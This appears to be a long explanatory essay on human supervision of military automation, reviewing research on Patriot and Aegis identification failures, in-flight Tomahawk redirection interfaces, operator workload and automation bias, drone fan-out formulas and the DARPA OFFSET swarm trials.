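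None of this fixes IFF. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) rated electronic identification as having "low reliability". The Defense Science Board said that the encrypted mode had performed very poorly, as in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had put enough effort into fixing it. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check with a control authority after each take-off. These measures are modest, but the board of inquiry was confident that a working encrypted reply would have saved the Tornado.

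### How the Navy runs Aegis

Aegis can do much the same things as Patriot, including firing without human action at threats that meet preset conditions. Kahn and colleagues compare how the Army and Navy organise people around the two systems. The Army put two people in a van and taught them to trust the computer. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work on identifying a contact, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the IFF equipment may be malfunctioning, and tells crews to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that doesn't reply.

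It is hard to show that the Navy's approach is safer, though it looks better on paper. The same manual says that if time is short and no correct reply comes, the crew must assume the contact is an enemy. The Patriot crew did much the same with the Tornado. The Vincennes was an Aegis ship, and so is the cruiser Gettysburg, which shot down a US F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024 (Fabey, *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*). Both aviators ejected safely. According to New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), the ship had mistaken the jet for a Houthi missile.

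### Patriot in 2025 and 2026

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) still lists Patriot and Aegis among the weapons that can select and engage targets on their own under defined conditions. Operating conditions have become more demanding. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses* describes US Army air defenders as facing the largest air and missile defence fight in the country's history. Myers (2026), in *Army re-evaluating munitions procurement goals as Iran war continues*, reports that buying more Patriot missiles was a top Army priority by October 2026, as the war against Iran continued.

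On 2 March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters in an incident that may not have involved a Patriot. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences. New Lines Magazine wrote that the general consensus pointed to a Patriot, and compared the incident with the 2003 shootdowns. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the matter suspected a Kuwaiti F/A-18.

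None of these accounts includes the mode in which Patriot crews have been firing. Automatic mode makes most sense against heavy missile attacks, so the Army may have gone back to it, but it could also have kept the requirement for explicit consent it added after 2003.

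## The Tactical Tomahawk: redirecting missiles in flight

Unlike a Patriot crew, which decides whether to fire, the operator who supervises a Tactical Tomahawk starts work after someone else has launched the missile. The operator usually has minutes, rather than seconds, to make a decision.

The Tomahawk is a cruise missile, in effect a small pilotless jet with a warhead. The US Navy fires it from ships and submarines at targets on land up to about 1,000 miles away. It flies at about 550 miles an hour, so the longest flights take nearly two hours. Early versions were "fire-and-forget". After the 1991 Gulf War, the U.S. Naval Institute (1992) listed this as a disadvantage compared with aircraft, because nobody could recall the missile and it had no pilot to refine the aim or attack a target that appeared during the flight.

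The Tactical Tomahawk, which the Navy began to introduce around 2004, has a two-way radio link. In flight it can send its position, condition and limited imagery, and receive an order to attack a different target. The Navy also wanted missiles that could circle over an area until a target appeared, and it foresaw strikes of up to 128 missiles. Somebody now had to keep track of them all and decide which to divert when the plan changed. *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum* explains that nobody did this job yet, so designers could not begin as they normally do, by studying the people who already do it.

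Most of the public research on redirecting Tomahawks in flight uses an interface that Cummings developed, with Navy funding, alongside Stephanie Guerlain, a systems engineer at the University of Virginia. They tested it on students and sailors. The control system on Navy ships is a different product with many more functions, and the Navy has published much less about it.

### What the two screens showed

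*Operator Support Concepts for Tomahawk Strike Management*, by LoPresto, Pollack and colleagues, described a 1995 prototype screen for redirecting Tomahawks, which predated the missile that could use it. While a strike went to plan, the display stayed green and blue and the operator had nothing to do. When a missile failed, it turned red and the computer ranked ways to recover, such as diverting another missile. The designers worried that operators would confuse a recommended action with what was happening, so they moved the recommendations off the map into separate panels. They also realised that operators should mainly watch whether each target still had enough missiles, which a map shows badly, so they added a table for it.

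Cummings and Guerlain also split the information between a map and a table, this time on two screens. The right-hand screen showed every missile and target on a map of the terrain. A time bar showed when each missile would launch, reach its target and run out of fuel, relative to the current time. The left-hand screen had a chat box and a table called the decision matrix.

The matrix had one row for each missile that could still change course and one column for each target. A shaded cell with a "D" marked a missile's current target. A number in another cell was the time left to redirect the missile to that target, and an empty cell meant that the missile could not go there. The bottom rows showed how many missiles each target needed and how many were on their way.

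The chat box carried three kinds of message: background information, reports from the missiles on their position and condition, and messages that required the operator to act or to answer a superior. The operator could filter them by kind.

### One redirection, step by step

Suppose an enemy air-defence launcher switches on its radar during a strike. A superior assigns it to the operator over a data link, and it appears in the matrix as a red column that is one missile short. The operator reads down the column. The missiles and times here are invented.

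| Missile | Current job | Time left to divert it | What the strike gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Circling in reserve | 10 min | Its only reserve |
| 2 | Bridge, high priority | 6 min | The bridge |
| 3 | Truck park, low priority | 90 s | The truck park |
| 4 | Factory | Cannot reach the launcher | |

Diverting missile 1 would leave every planned attack in place, but a message in the chat box has warned that a second launcher will probably switch on within the hour, and only missile 1 will still be flying by then. The operator would therefore prefer to divert missile 3, which is possible only for the next 90 seconds. An operator who thinks for two minutes has to give up either the reserve or the attack on the bridge.

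Once the operator sends the order, the missile's computer works out the new route. The truck park no longer has a missile assigned to it. The operator can look for a replacement, which may leave another target without enough missiles, or accept that nothing will hit the truck park.

If the operator does nothing, all four missiles continue their current missions. This default is safer than Patriot's automatic mode when the risk is choosing a new target by mistake, but it is worse if the danger is at the old target.

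### Which steps to automate

Cummings and Guerlain decided how much of this the computer should do by using a decision ladder, a diagram that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen devised in the 1970s. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* explains that the ladder sets out everything somebody has to find out and decide, without assuming whether a person or a computer does it.

The steps up the left side start with the first alert, followed by observing the missiles and targets and then identifying the missiles that could do the job. At the top, the decision-maker compares the options and predicts the consequences, repeating this as often as necessary. The steps down the right side are choosing a missile, preparing the commands and sending them.

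People can take shortcuts across the ladder. If a superior orders the operator to use missile 2, the operator goes straight from the alert to the commands without comparing options. Automation also creates shortcuts, and Cummings and Guerlain used the diagram to see what an operator would no longer know after each shortcut.

They concluded that the computer should find the candidate missiles by itself and then display them. Finding them requires checking fuel, warheads and similar details, which a person would struggle to do for 128 missiles. Operators who leave this to the computer don't miss anything they need to know later.

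Comparing the candidates is different because no fixed rule determines which missile is "best". An operator may know that another target is likely to appear, or that one missile's communications are getting worse, and the program may be unable to account for this. Cummings and Guerlain therefore ruled out high automation here. They were also wary of letting the computer choose and the operator approve or veto. An operator who hasn't compared the missiles has little basis for judging the computer's choice and may just accept it.

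The ladder did not settle whether the computer could at least offer advice, so they ran an experiment.

### Filtering against recommending

The experiment compared two paper versions of the matrix. The plain version showed only which missiles could reach the urgent target and how long the operator had to divert each one. The other version added a circle beside each candidate, shaded from white for a poor fit to black for the best. A formula set the shade based on the time to impact, the priorities of the missile and target, and how long the missile could loiter.

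On the ten-level scale, the plain matrix is at level 3, because the computer narrows the options, and the one with circles is at level 4, because it recommends one. (The paper itself labels them 1 and 2, which doesn't fit its own table of the scale.)

Seventy engineering undergraduates at Virginia had about an hour and a half of training, and the 64 who passed a quiz took part. Each student solved one problem with the circles and one without. They listened to a briefing, looked at a projected map and marked a missile on the printed matrix while a fellow student timed them with a stopwatch. For half the students, the briefing for the problem with circles included intelligence that the formula could not use and that made its top choice wrong.

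| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Decision time, with circles against without | Significantly faster with circles, F(1,62) = 37.1, p < .001 |
| Correct answers, with circles against without | No significant difference, p = .222 |
| Correct answers with circles, good advice against bad | Significantly fewer correct with bad advice, p = .024 |

Bad advice did not slow anyone down, which suggests that the students didn't notice a conflict and stop to think about it.

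The third result is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. The students with bad advice also had an extra piece of intelligence to take into account, so their problem may have been harder. Comparing them with students who had the same piece of intelligence but no circles would help separate the two explanations, but the paper does not report that comparison. The statistical test is also an odd choice, because it is meant for paired answers from the same people, and different students got the good and the bad advice. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that the result does not establish cause and effect.

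They do cite a study that made the right comparison, between pilots with and without a computer's advice on dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with the advice did better than unaided ones when it was accurate, and worse when it was wrong. Its researchers recommended displays that present the situation over displays that tell the pilot what to do, unless the advice is perfectly reliable.

Cummings and Guerlain dropped the circles from the next prototype, which found the candidates automatically and left the choice to the operator. They planned to reconsider once they knew more about how people made these decisions. I think this was the right decision on thin evidence, because the circles had saved time without making the students more accurate, and sending a missile to the wrong place is a hard mistake to correct.

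The matrix helped even without the advice. Jones and Guerlain (2004) confirmed this in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, which compared interfaces with and without the matrix in a later experiment with 42 Virginia students.

### Eight, twelve or sixteen missiles

The next prototype ran on computers, and 42 US Navy personnel tried it. Each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, redirecting them to urgent targets and answering questions in the chat box. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that 13 or 14 people supervised each number of missiles, and that new targets arrived every four minutes in one condition and every two in the other.

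At both speeds, the people with 16 missiles did significantly worse than those with 8 or 12. They did worse on three performance measures and had poorer situation awareness. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline with 17 aircraft, compared with 10 or 11. The limit came from making decisions and keeping track of the missiles, since participants did not have to steer them.

The best predictor the researchers proposed was utilisation, the share of working time an operator spends on tasks. They concluded that performance drops significantly once utilisation passes about 70%.

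In a hypothetical half-hour shift, ten urgent targets appear and each takes a minute to deal with, or 10 minutes of work in total. Each missile also takes 45 seconds of attention over the half hour, for reading its reports and checking its progress.

| Missiles | Urgent targets | Watching missiles | Total busy time | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 min | 6 min | 16 min | 53% |
| 12 | 10 min | 9 min | 19 min | 63% |
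| 16 | 10 min | 12 min | 22 min | 73% |

With 16 missiles, performance suffers even though this operator still has eight free minutes. If targets appear at random, nearly three in four will arrive while the operator is busy with something else. The operator can put some of that work aside but has to pick it up again later, and meanwhile the time left to divert each missile is running out. An operator who is busy 73% of the time can therefore fall behind several times in a shift.

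Both numbers are tentative. The experiment tested only three loads, so it can't show exactly where between 12 and 16 missiles problems begin. Jones and Guerlain tested the same three loads with students and did not confirm the earlier estimates. Students and sailors may perform differently, or the limit may depend heavily on the display and the task. The 70% figure is more useful than the 16-missile figure because designers can apply it to other jobs, but someone still has to measure how long each task takes.

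Cummings wrote in the paper on instant messages that situation awareness did not differ significantly between workload levels, which seems to contradict the drop at 16 missiles. "Workload" there may mean how fast the targets arrived, as it does in one of the charts from the experiment, in which case both statements could be true.

### The sailors who answered their messages first

The researchers used the questions in the chat box partly to gauge workload, from the time a sailor took to answer, and situation awareness, from the accuracy of the answer. Typical questions were how many missiles would have hit their targets by 07:30, or which missile could reach a certain target soonest. The researchers repeatedly told the sailors that redirecting missiles came first and that answering the questions was the least important task.

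Many answered the questions first anyway. Cummings (2004), in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, classed people as "chatty" if they were still answering ten seconds after an alert that a missile needed redirecting. Chatty sailors had lower overall scores for the speed and accuracy of their decisions. The correlation was −0.292 (p = .008), so chattiness was associated with about 9% of the variation in scores. Chattiness remained a significant predictor when the analysis controlled for the other main factors.

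Cummings calls this analysis exploratory because the experiment was not designed for it. The p-value also seems to have been calculated as if each sailor's two sessions were independent. With 42 independent scores, the same correlation would have a p-value of about .06. People who were already struggling may also have turned to the questions because the questions were easier.

The behaviour is believable, and the interface probably encouraged it. The questions appeared as "action messages", the same category as orders, and a superior was supposedly waiting for the reply. Sailors learn to answer superiors promptly, and a briefing before an experiment may not change that habit.

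Navy ships were already using chat as a main way to communicate during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and Cummings quotes a military spokesman who called managing it a "nightmare" at times. Software could ease this by holding back less urgent messages until the operator is free, but it might hold back something that matters later. Cummings gives the example of two ships discussing a minor weapons fault. The discussion seems irrelevant to a third ship until that ship's own system fails and one of the others has to take over its missiles.

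### StrikeView: a change of plan with 90 seconds left

Cummings's group later built StrikeView, an interface for matching missiles to missions before launch. A planner could match them by hand or press a button to have the computer generate a plan. The computer's plan always met the hard requirements, which were the right warhead and navigation equipment, but it was usually not the best plan possible.

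In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested how people used the button when they had little time. They analysed results from 16 participants, mostly from MIT, who each did two five-minute scenarios. Nothing changed during one scenario, but in the other, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes that reversed the missions' order of priority, leaving participants 90 seconds to plan again.

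The odds of calling on the computer doubled under time pressure (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Performance did not differ significantly between the scenarios. The time pressure may have been too mild to affect performance, or the computer's help may have made up for it. With 16 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

In interviews afterwards, several participants said they realised too late that they should have used the computer, but had been under too much pressure to think straight. Others had refused to use it because they knew its plans were imperfect, and they seemed to suffer most when the orders changed. The participant with the best score in the rushed scenario considered the computer's plan good enough, accepted it, and changed one pair of missiles.

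That seems to favour recommendations, unlike the paper test with the circles. But StrikeView never gave participants a plan that broke the hard requirements, so relying on it carried little risk. The experiment shows that people rely on automation more when time is short, but it does not show whether they would have caught a serious mistake.

Cummings and colleagues report that military personnel tried two displays for this kind of problem and were dissatisfied with both. A detailed table took too much work to use. A graphical display with a search tool was easier, but they felt it left out information they needed to understand the problem fully.

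### The consoles on Navy ships

The real Tactical Tomahawk control system has to prepare and launch missiles as well as communicate with them in flight. Kellmeyer and Osga (2004), in *From Legacy C2 Systems Toward Mission-Centered Design*, describe how a Navy laboratory in San Diego redesigned the system's interface. The existing menus followed the structure of the software, so operators had to remember which windows they needed for each job. The laboratory added a Task Manager, which listed each strike as a row of steps and used colours to show how complete each step was and whether it had problems.

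Twenty-one American and British sailors compared the two designs. With the Task Manager they spent about 11 minutes navigating through a mission instead of 15, and completed nearly twice as many of the side tasks that measured their spare attention. In a separate test, ten operators each worked alone for 90 minutes on tasks that a team of four would normally spread over several hours. Together they made 309 of 312 launches on time.

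These results are impressive for launching missiles, but they are much weaker evidence about redirecting them, because the comparison of the two designs left out the new job of monitoring missiles in flight and the published score for the solo test counts launches. Replacing four people with one also removes three who might have noticed a mistake. Kellmeyer and Osga write that busy operators would sometimes use the computer's "80% effective" draft unchanged and refine it only when they had time. The best StrikeView participant did roughly the same.

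Another team worked on the interface from 2004 to 2010. According to Rigsbee and Fitzpatrick (2012), in *User-Centered Design*, the interface had become less intuitive as the Navy added functions. They interviewed dozens of sailors on ships and in training centres, and designed mainly for beginners because they thought an interface that beginners could understand would reduce everyone's workload. Some young sailors wanted something like an Xbox, which the ships' old hardware could not support. Security rules kept Rigsbee and Fitzpatrick from publishing the screens or task analysis.

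In its early years, the Navy's system could not reliably perform the in-flight functions that made the missile new. DOT&E (2004), the Pentagon office that checks whether weapons work in realistic use, reported on the system's operational tests in *Tactical Tomahawk Weapon System (TTWS)*. It found the system effective if crews used it like the older Tomahawk, but neither effective nor suitable for the full range of activity after launch. It advised against using the in-flight functions until the Navy had fixed problems with communications bandwidth, operator training and documentation.

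Two years later, DOT&E's *Tomahawk Missile and Tomahawk Command and Control System* still described control after launch as "high risk". The Navy had postponed a major test of it by about a year because of software problems between the planning and control systems. The Pentagon's testers were advising crews not to redirect any missiles in flight at the same time as researchers were measuring whether a sailor could handle 16.

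The Navy kept developing the system, and the Tomahawk as a whole was rated effective and suitable in later tests. DOT&E now describes control after launch as one of the shipboard system's standard functions. The current missiles are the Block IV (the original Tactical Tomahawk) and its successor, the Block V.

### What the operator knows about the new target

In the research interface, an urgent target appeared with a name, a location on the map, a priority and the number of missiles it needed. Someone higher in the chain of command had already decided to attack it. The operator chose which missile to send, and the experiments measured how quickly and how well people made that choice.

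A goal change therefore involves at least two decisions, and a person can make the second carefully while knowing almost nothing about the first. The formula behind the circles did not account for people near the target. StrikeView's criteria also concerned the missiles and the mission, such as the chance of a hit and the number of days until the ship was due in port. Leaving out nearby people is reasonable in experiments on workload, but an operator using only these displays would not know whether the launcher was parked beside a school.

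On a real ship, the operator may get more information from intelligence reports or a superior. But asking a superior takes time, and in the example above the operator had 90 seconds to divert the best missile. The chat experiments suggest another difficulty, since a message about civilians would have arrived in the same chat box as a question about how many missiles would land by 07:30.

How much deliberation a redirection skips depends on the kind of target. DOT&E distinguished between sending a missile to an alternate target that planners had prepared before launch and changing its mission to attack a new one. Analysts and lawyers can review a prepared alternate in advance, so the main risk is that something has changed since. If the target is new, they have to do the same work in the time left to divert the missile, or leave part of it out.

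Planners may have months to prepare an attack on a bridge or a factory. They can compare sources, estimate how many civilians are nearby at different hours, choose a smaller warhead or a night attack, and show the plan to someone who disagrees with it. An operator redirecting a missile already in the air cannot change its warhead or wait until night, so the available missiles limit the possible precautions as well as the military options.

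Longer planning is not always better. A target file can be wrong or out of date, and a new report from someone watching the site may be more useful than months of old photographs. A mobile launcher may also fire at aircraft and be somewhere else by the next day. These are reasons to act on good recent information, but having only a few minutes to decide does not ensure that the information is good.

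### What redirecting can prevent

Older Tomahawks could not be redirected or called off after launch. If civilians took shelter in a target building an hour into the flight, the missile would still hit it. The Tactical Tomahawk's two-way link gives people up to two hours to act on a warning, and lets them fulfil the legal duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

For this to work, someone has to be watching the target, the warning has to reach the operator, the operator has to notice it, and the link to the missile has to hold. The bandwidth and training problems that DOT&E found would have weakened two of these conditions. A recall function that fails half the time might even do harm if commanders approve riskier launches because they believe they can change their minds.

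In the 1995 design, the missile's infrared seeker could send the operator a single video frame as the missile approached its target. The frame was mainly for judging the damage from earlier missiles, so that the operator could send later ones elsewhere. That could prevent some deaths, such as those of rescuers digging in a building that earlier missiles had already destroyed. But one infrared frame late in the flight is poor evidence of who is inside a building that is still standing.

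Cummings and Guerlain's experiments also involved redirecting missiles to new targets, and their published results do not measure how well operators call off an attack to protect people on the ground. Calling off an attack is a different task, because the operator has to notice a reason to stop when no red column has appeared, and gets no score for leaving a target alone. Unless someone has prepared a safe way to dispose of the missile, such as ditching it in empty sea within range, the operator can spare the first target only by choosing another.

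## One operator and many drones: how much a person can supervise

In Cummings's experiments, one sailor could manage about a dozen Tomahawks, which flew themselves one way to targets that somebody else had chosen. Drones need more supervision because they circle, search, return to refuel and run into problems. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, noted that the US military's Predator and Shadow drones each needed a crew of two. The Pentagon wanted one person to direct several aircraft instead, mainly to save staff. Small drones have strengthened the case for this. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, describe a Pentagon trial in which the cheapest drone cost about $750, a price that makes it hard to justify training and paying a pilot for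 each one.

### What the operator commands

A person or an automated system has to keep a drone in stable flight, steer it to the right place at the right time, and manage the mission, including the sensors and any weapons. If one of these jobs fails, the ones after it fail too, so a person who has to fly the aircraft has little attention left for the mission.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared eight earlier studies of people supervising drones or missiles. A computer handled the flying in all of them, and the number of vehicles per operator rose as the computer took on more of the other tasks.

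| Navigation | Mission decisions | Most vehicles one person handled |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 1 |
| Computer, with approval | Person | 2 |
| Person | Computer proposes | 2 |
| Computer, mostly with approval | Computer proposes | 4–5 |
| Computer alone | Computer proposes | 8–12 |

These numbers are rough because the reviewers assigned the levels of automation afterwards, every study used a simulator, and "handled" usually meant that an expert observer thought the operator was doing acceptably.

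In the bottom row, the operator specifies areas to search, tasks to do and priorities among them, instead of flight paths. In *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), for example, the operator marks regions of interest on a tablet, and the drones plan their own movements so that the time they spend in each region matches the importance the operator gave it. If one drone drops out, the operator doesn't have to reassign its share.

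### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one operator can supervise. Robotics researchers first estimated it for ground robots with a simple formula:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

- FO is fan-out.
- NT, neglect time, is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level.
- IT, interaction time, is how long the operator needs to bring it back up to that level.

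Suppose a drone can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of an operator's attention. Fan-out is 10 / 2 + 1 = 6, because the operator can deal with five other drones while the first is working alone.

Six drones at 2 minutes each take up this operator's whole 12-minute cycle, a utilisation of 100%. Performance suffers above about 70%, and staying below that level would mean supervising at most four drones.

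The formula also assumes that every drone gets attention the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that vehicles spend waiting:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

WT = (WTQ₁ + … + WTQ_X) + (WTSA₁ + … + WTSA_Y)

- WT is the total waiting time before the operator turns to the vehicle.
- WTQ is time in a queue, while the operator is busy with another vehicle. X is the number of queues that form.
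- WTSA is time lost because the operator hasn't noticed that the vehicle needs help, which is a failure of situation awareness. Y is the number of such lapses.
- WTI, a further kind of wait, is the time a vehicle spends waiting while the operator works out what to do with it. IT already includes this, so the formula doesn't add it again.

If each drone in the example waits 1 minute in a queue and 2 minutes for the operator to notice it, WT is 3 minutes and fan-out is 10 / (2 + 3) + 1 = 3. That is half the earlier number, although the drones are as capable and the operator works as fast as before.

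One weakness is that the formula uses a fixed waiting time, although queues get shorter with fewer drones. Waits measured with six drones would make the estimate too low for someone supervising three. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction, but even a limit depends on measuring the waits with about the right number of vehicles.

### Four drones at rising levels of automation

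The waiting times came from an experiment at MIT. Twelve people, most of them officer cadets or serving officers, each supervised four simulated drones sent to destroy air defences. The drones took off with a complete plan, which the operator had to adjust when something changed, such as a new threat on the route or a drone breaking down. The operator also answered questions in a chat box.

Each person used one of four versions of the display. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell place these versions roughly on the ten-level scale.

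| Version | Level | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | A table of times and targets |
| Passive | 2 | The same information as a coloured timeline |
| Active | 4 | The timeline, with warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them |
| Super active | 6 | The timeline, with the computer arming and firing unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds |

Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. The simulation ran about four times faster than real time.

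Which version people used made no significant difference to performance in the quieter session, but in the busy one those with the active version did worst, although it was meant to help them. It highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once, and operators became fixated on smoothing these out while drones that needed help immediately were left waiting. They kept asking headquarters to delay attacks, often so late that headquarters was almost certain to refuse, and a delay for one target usually upset the timing of the next.

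Most of the waiting, 63% in the quiet session and 72% in the busy one, happened because the operator had not noticed a problem. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in queues and 82 seconds for waits while the operator worked on a solution. When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting times in the formula, estimated fan-out for the busy session fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the version. It fell least with the super active version, in which the computer did the arming and firing.

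*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), the full report on the experiment, concluded that a person can supervise only a limited number of vehicles, however autonomous they are. More autonomy shortens queues and makes each problem quicker to solve, but it doesn't guarantee that the person notices the problem.

Overloaded operators coped in two ways. One operator concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to supervise all four, missed six targets, left one drone circling for nearly five minutes and sent another through a dangerous area. Ignoring some of the drones was the better strategy. An ignored drone is much safer if it holds its fire than if it fires after 30 seconds.

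### Did the veto produce automation bias?

During the sessions, headquarters sometimes took a target off the list. A red message appeared in the chat box with a sound, and the operator had to make sure that no drone attacked that target. Each operator nominally had three such chances to make a mistake in the busy session and two in the quiet one. The twelve operators destroyed seven wrong targets in the busy sessions and one in the quiet ones, or very roughly 19% and 4% of the chances.

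People using the super active version destroyed more wrong targets than those using the passive or active versions, yet they scored highest for understanding the current situation. Cummings and Mitchell attributed the errors to automation bias under management by exception. They thought operators were content to let the computer fire and didn't check its targets against the updated list. They concluded that a veto may not be enough where a mistaken shot would have very serious consequences, even if it improves overall performance.

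The evidence for this is thin. Only three people used each version, and Mitchell and colleagues found no significant difference in wrong targets between versions (p = .878). People with the manual version also made more of these mistakes than the two middle groups, even though they had no automatic firing to be complacent about. They may have been too busy to read the message. The article and the full report also disagree about the awareness scores. According to the article, the scores came from answers in the chat box, but according to the full report, the researchers dropped those answers as unreliable and used an observer's ratings instead.

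Still, the veto was demanding for operators. The plan had 19 targets, and for each one the computer opened a 30-second veto period for arming and another for firing. If an operator's drones attacked all 19 and none of the periods overlapped, the 38 periods would take up 19 minutes of a 30-minute session. The operator would have a decision pending for most of the session while also rerouting drones and answering messages.

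The problem remains when operators must approve actions instead of vetoing them. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a study of armed drones in which operators accepted or rejected the computer's proposals. The proposals were usually right, and the operators came to accept them automatically. They killed more non-targets when the level of automation was higher.

### Setting goals for an automated planner

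A later MIT experiment let operators change the computer's planning goals. Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012), had 30 people, mostly students, each supervise two surveillance drones, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. Operators could not command individual vehicles. The vehicles divided the work among themselves through a kind of auction, each bidding for the tasks it could do best. When the planner found a plan at least 5% better than the current one, a button flashed green and the operator could accept, reject or modify the new plan.

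Whether one plan is better than another depends on the goals. The planner could give weight to five: covering new ground, doing the searches the operator had asked for, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Ten people had a planner with fixed goals, ten could choose one of the five as the top priority, and ten could tick any combination. Ticked goals got a weight of 1. Unticked goals got 0.05, except for destroying hostile targets, which got zero so that the computer would not plan attacks without permission. A person also had to identify each target and approve every launch.

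Each operator ran two 20-minute missions, one with fixed rules and one in which the rules changed every five minutes, for example from "find new targets and destroy nothing" to "destroy all hostile targets".

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall performance (ground covered, targets found, time spent tracking them and hostile targets destroyed). But people who could tick several goals answered more questions about the situation correctly than either other group. They were also better than the fixed-goal group at relabelling unknown targets when new intelligence arrived. They answered some messages faster, which suggests they had attention to spare, and rated their own performance and confidence higher.

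Operators who could set several goals at once changed them 12.4 times per mission on average, while those limited to one goal at a time made 28.3 changes. The fixed-goal group could not change its goals. Suppose a commander wants drones to track three trucks and save fuel. If the control accepts only one goal, the operator has to keep switching between the two and remember which is active.

Choosing a single goal did help when the mission had a single goal. In the first five minutes of the changing mission, when finding targets was the top priority, the single-goal group found the most. But three people in that group, and nobody in the other groups, destroyed a hostile target during the first ten minutes, when the rules forbade it. With only three cases, all three would fall in the same group by chance about 9% of the time. Clare and colleagues suspect that the constant switching made mistakes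 more likely.

Two safeguards failed to prevent those three mistakes. The operator had to select the goal of destroying targets and then approve the launch, but the same person did both and had presumably forgotten or misread the rule. This suggests that the operator should not have to weigh a prohibition against fuel and ground covered. When the rules forbid attacks, the interface could lock that option until somebody changes the rule.

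The experiment's results for goal controls are encouraging, but they don't show that operators understood the planner. One person who could select any combination of goals wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Others complained of idle vehicles and poor plans. An operator can know the planner's goals and still not know why it has left a drone idle.

### OFFSET: a hundred robots and one commander

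DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aimed for far more than four vehicles in a programme called OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which held six field exercises at military training sites. The goal, according to Brown (2023) in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, was to launch 250 air and ground vehicles from one small area. At least two teams built systems for a single operator. One is the subject of *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a study of whether one person can command more than 150 vehicles. Adams and colleagues studied the operators of the other, CCAST.

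A CCAST commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table, with the drones and ground robots moving through it. The commander could turn the model, zoom in, and point at a robot to see its battery, equipment and current task. Most orders were "tactics", such as surveying a building or exploring its interior. The commander chose a tactic and a place, and the software could pick suitable robots nearby. For larger operations, the team prepared a phased plan beforehand, and the commander pressed a virtual button to start each phase. Drones with low batteries returned automatically, and others could take over their tasks.

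Adams and colleagues measured workload during twelve shifts at the final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter measured noise in the room. Every five seconds, software turned these readings into estimates of mental, physical, speech and listening load, added a value for visual load, and combined them into one score. A score of 60 or more counted as overload and 25 or less as too little work.

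The score reached 60 in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or 3.1%. (The paper gives 3.2%, apparently because it divided by the number of normal readings.) These high scores covered about half an hour out of 17 hours, spread over eight of the twelve shifts. The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds. The score never fell to 25.

Some periods were harder than the average suggests. On the day important visitors came, the commander launched as many robots as possible at the start and then kept them busy. Robots blocked one another near the launch area, and the commander stepped in earlier than usual to clear them. During those 35 minutes, 16% of the workload estimates showed overload. The longest overload came the next day, when the mobile network kept failing and the commander struggled to get any orders through. Both cases suggest that a swarm is much easier to supervise when it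 runs smoothly.

The workload scores are less precise than they look. Eye-tracking equipment did not fit with the headset, so Adams and colleagues used a model's average for visual load, which could not capture sudden rises. One of the two commanders rated visual load as the largest part of the job. The noise meter failed on every shift, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values in a realistic range. Stress also seems to have made some scores too high by raising heart rate and breathing. The commanders' own ratings of their workload were generally lower than the estimates.

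Adams and colleagues answer "Yes!" to their title's question of whether one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots, and they make a good case that one person can keep a swarm at work. But both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. Other people swapped batteries, watched for safety, ran the software that passed on orders, and told the commander what to do next. On the visitors' day, the commander deployed 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and reached 103 vehicles later in the shift only after the team had added 30 simulated ones.

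Despite an apparent conflict, I think OFFSET is compatible with the MIT finding that lapses of awareness limit how many vehicles anyone can supervise, because the commander was mostly supervising tasks rather than individual robots. One order could send dozens of robots to survey buildings, and if some failed, the others carried on. The fan-out formula assumes that every vehicle matters and will eventually need individual help, but in a swarm of cheap robots, the commander doesn't have to notice when one stops.

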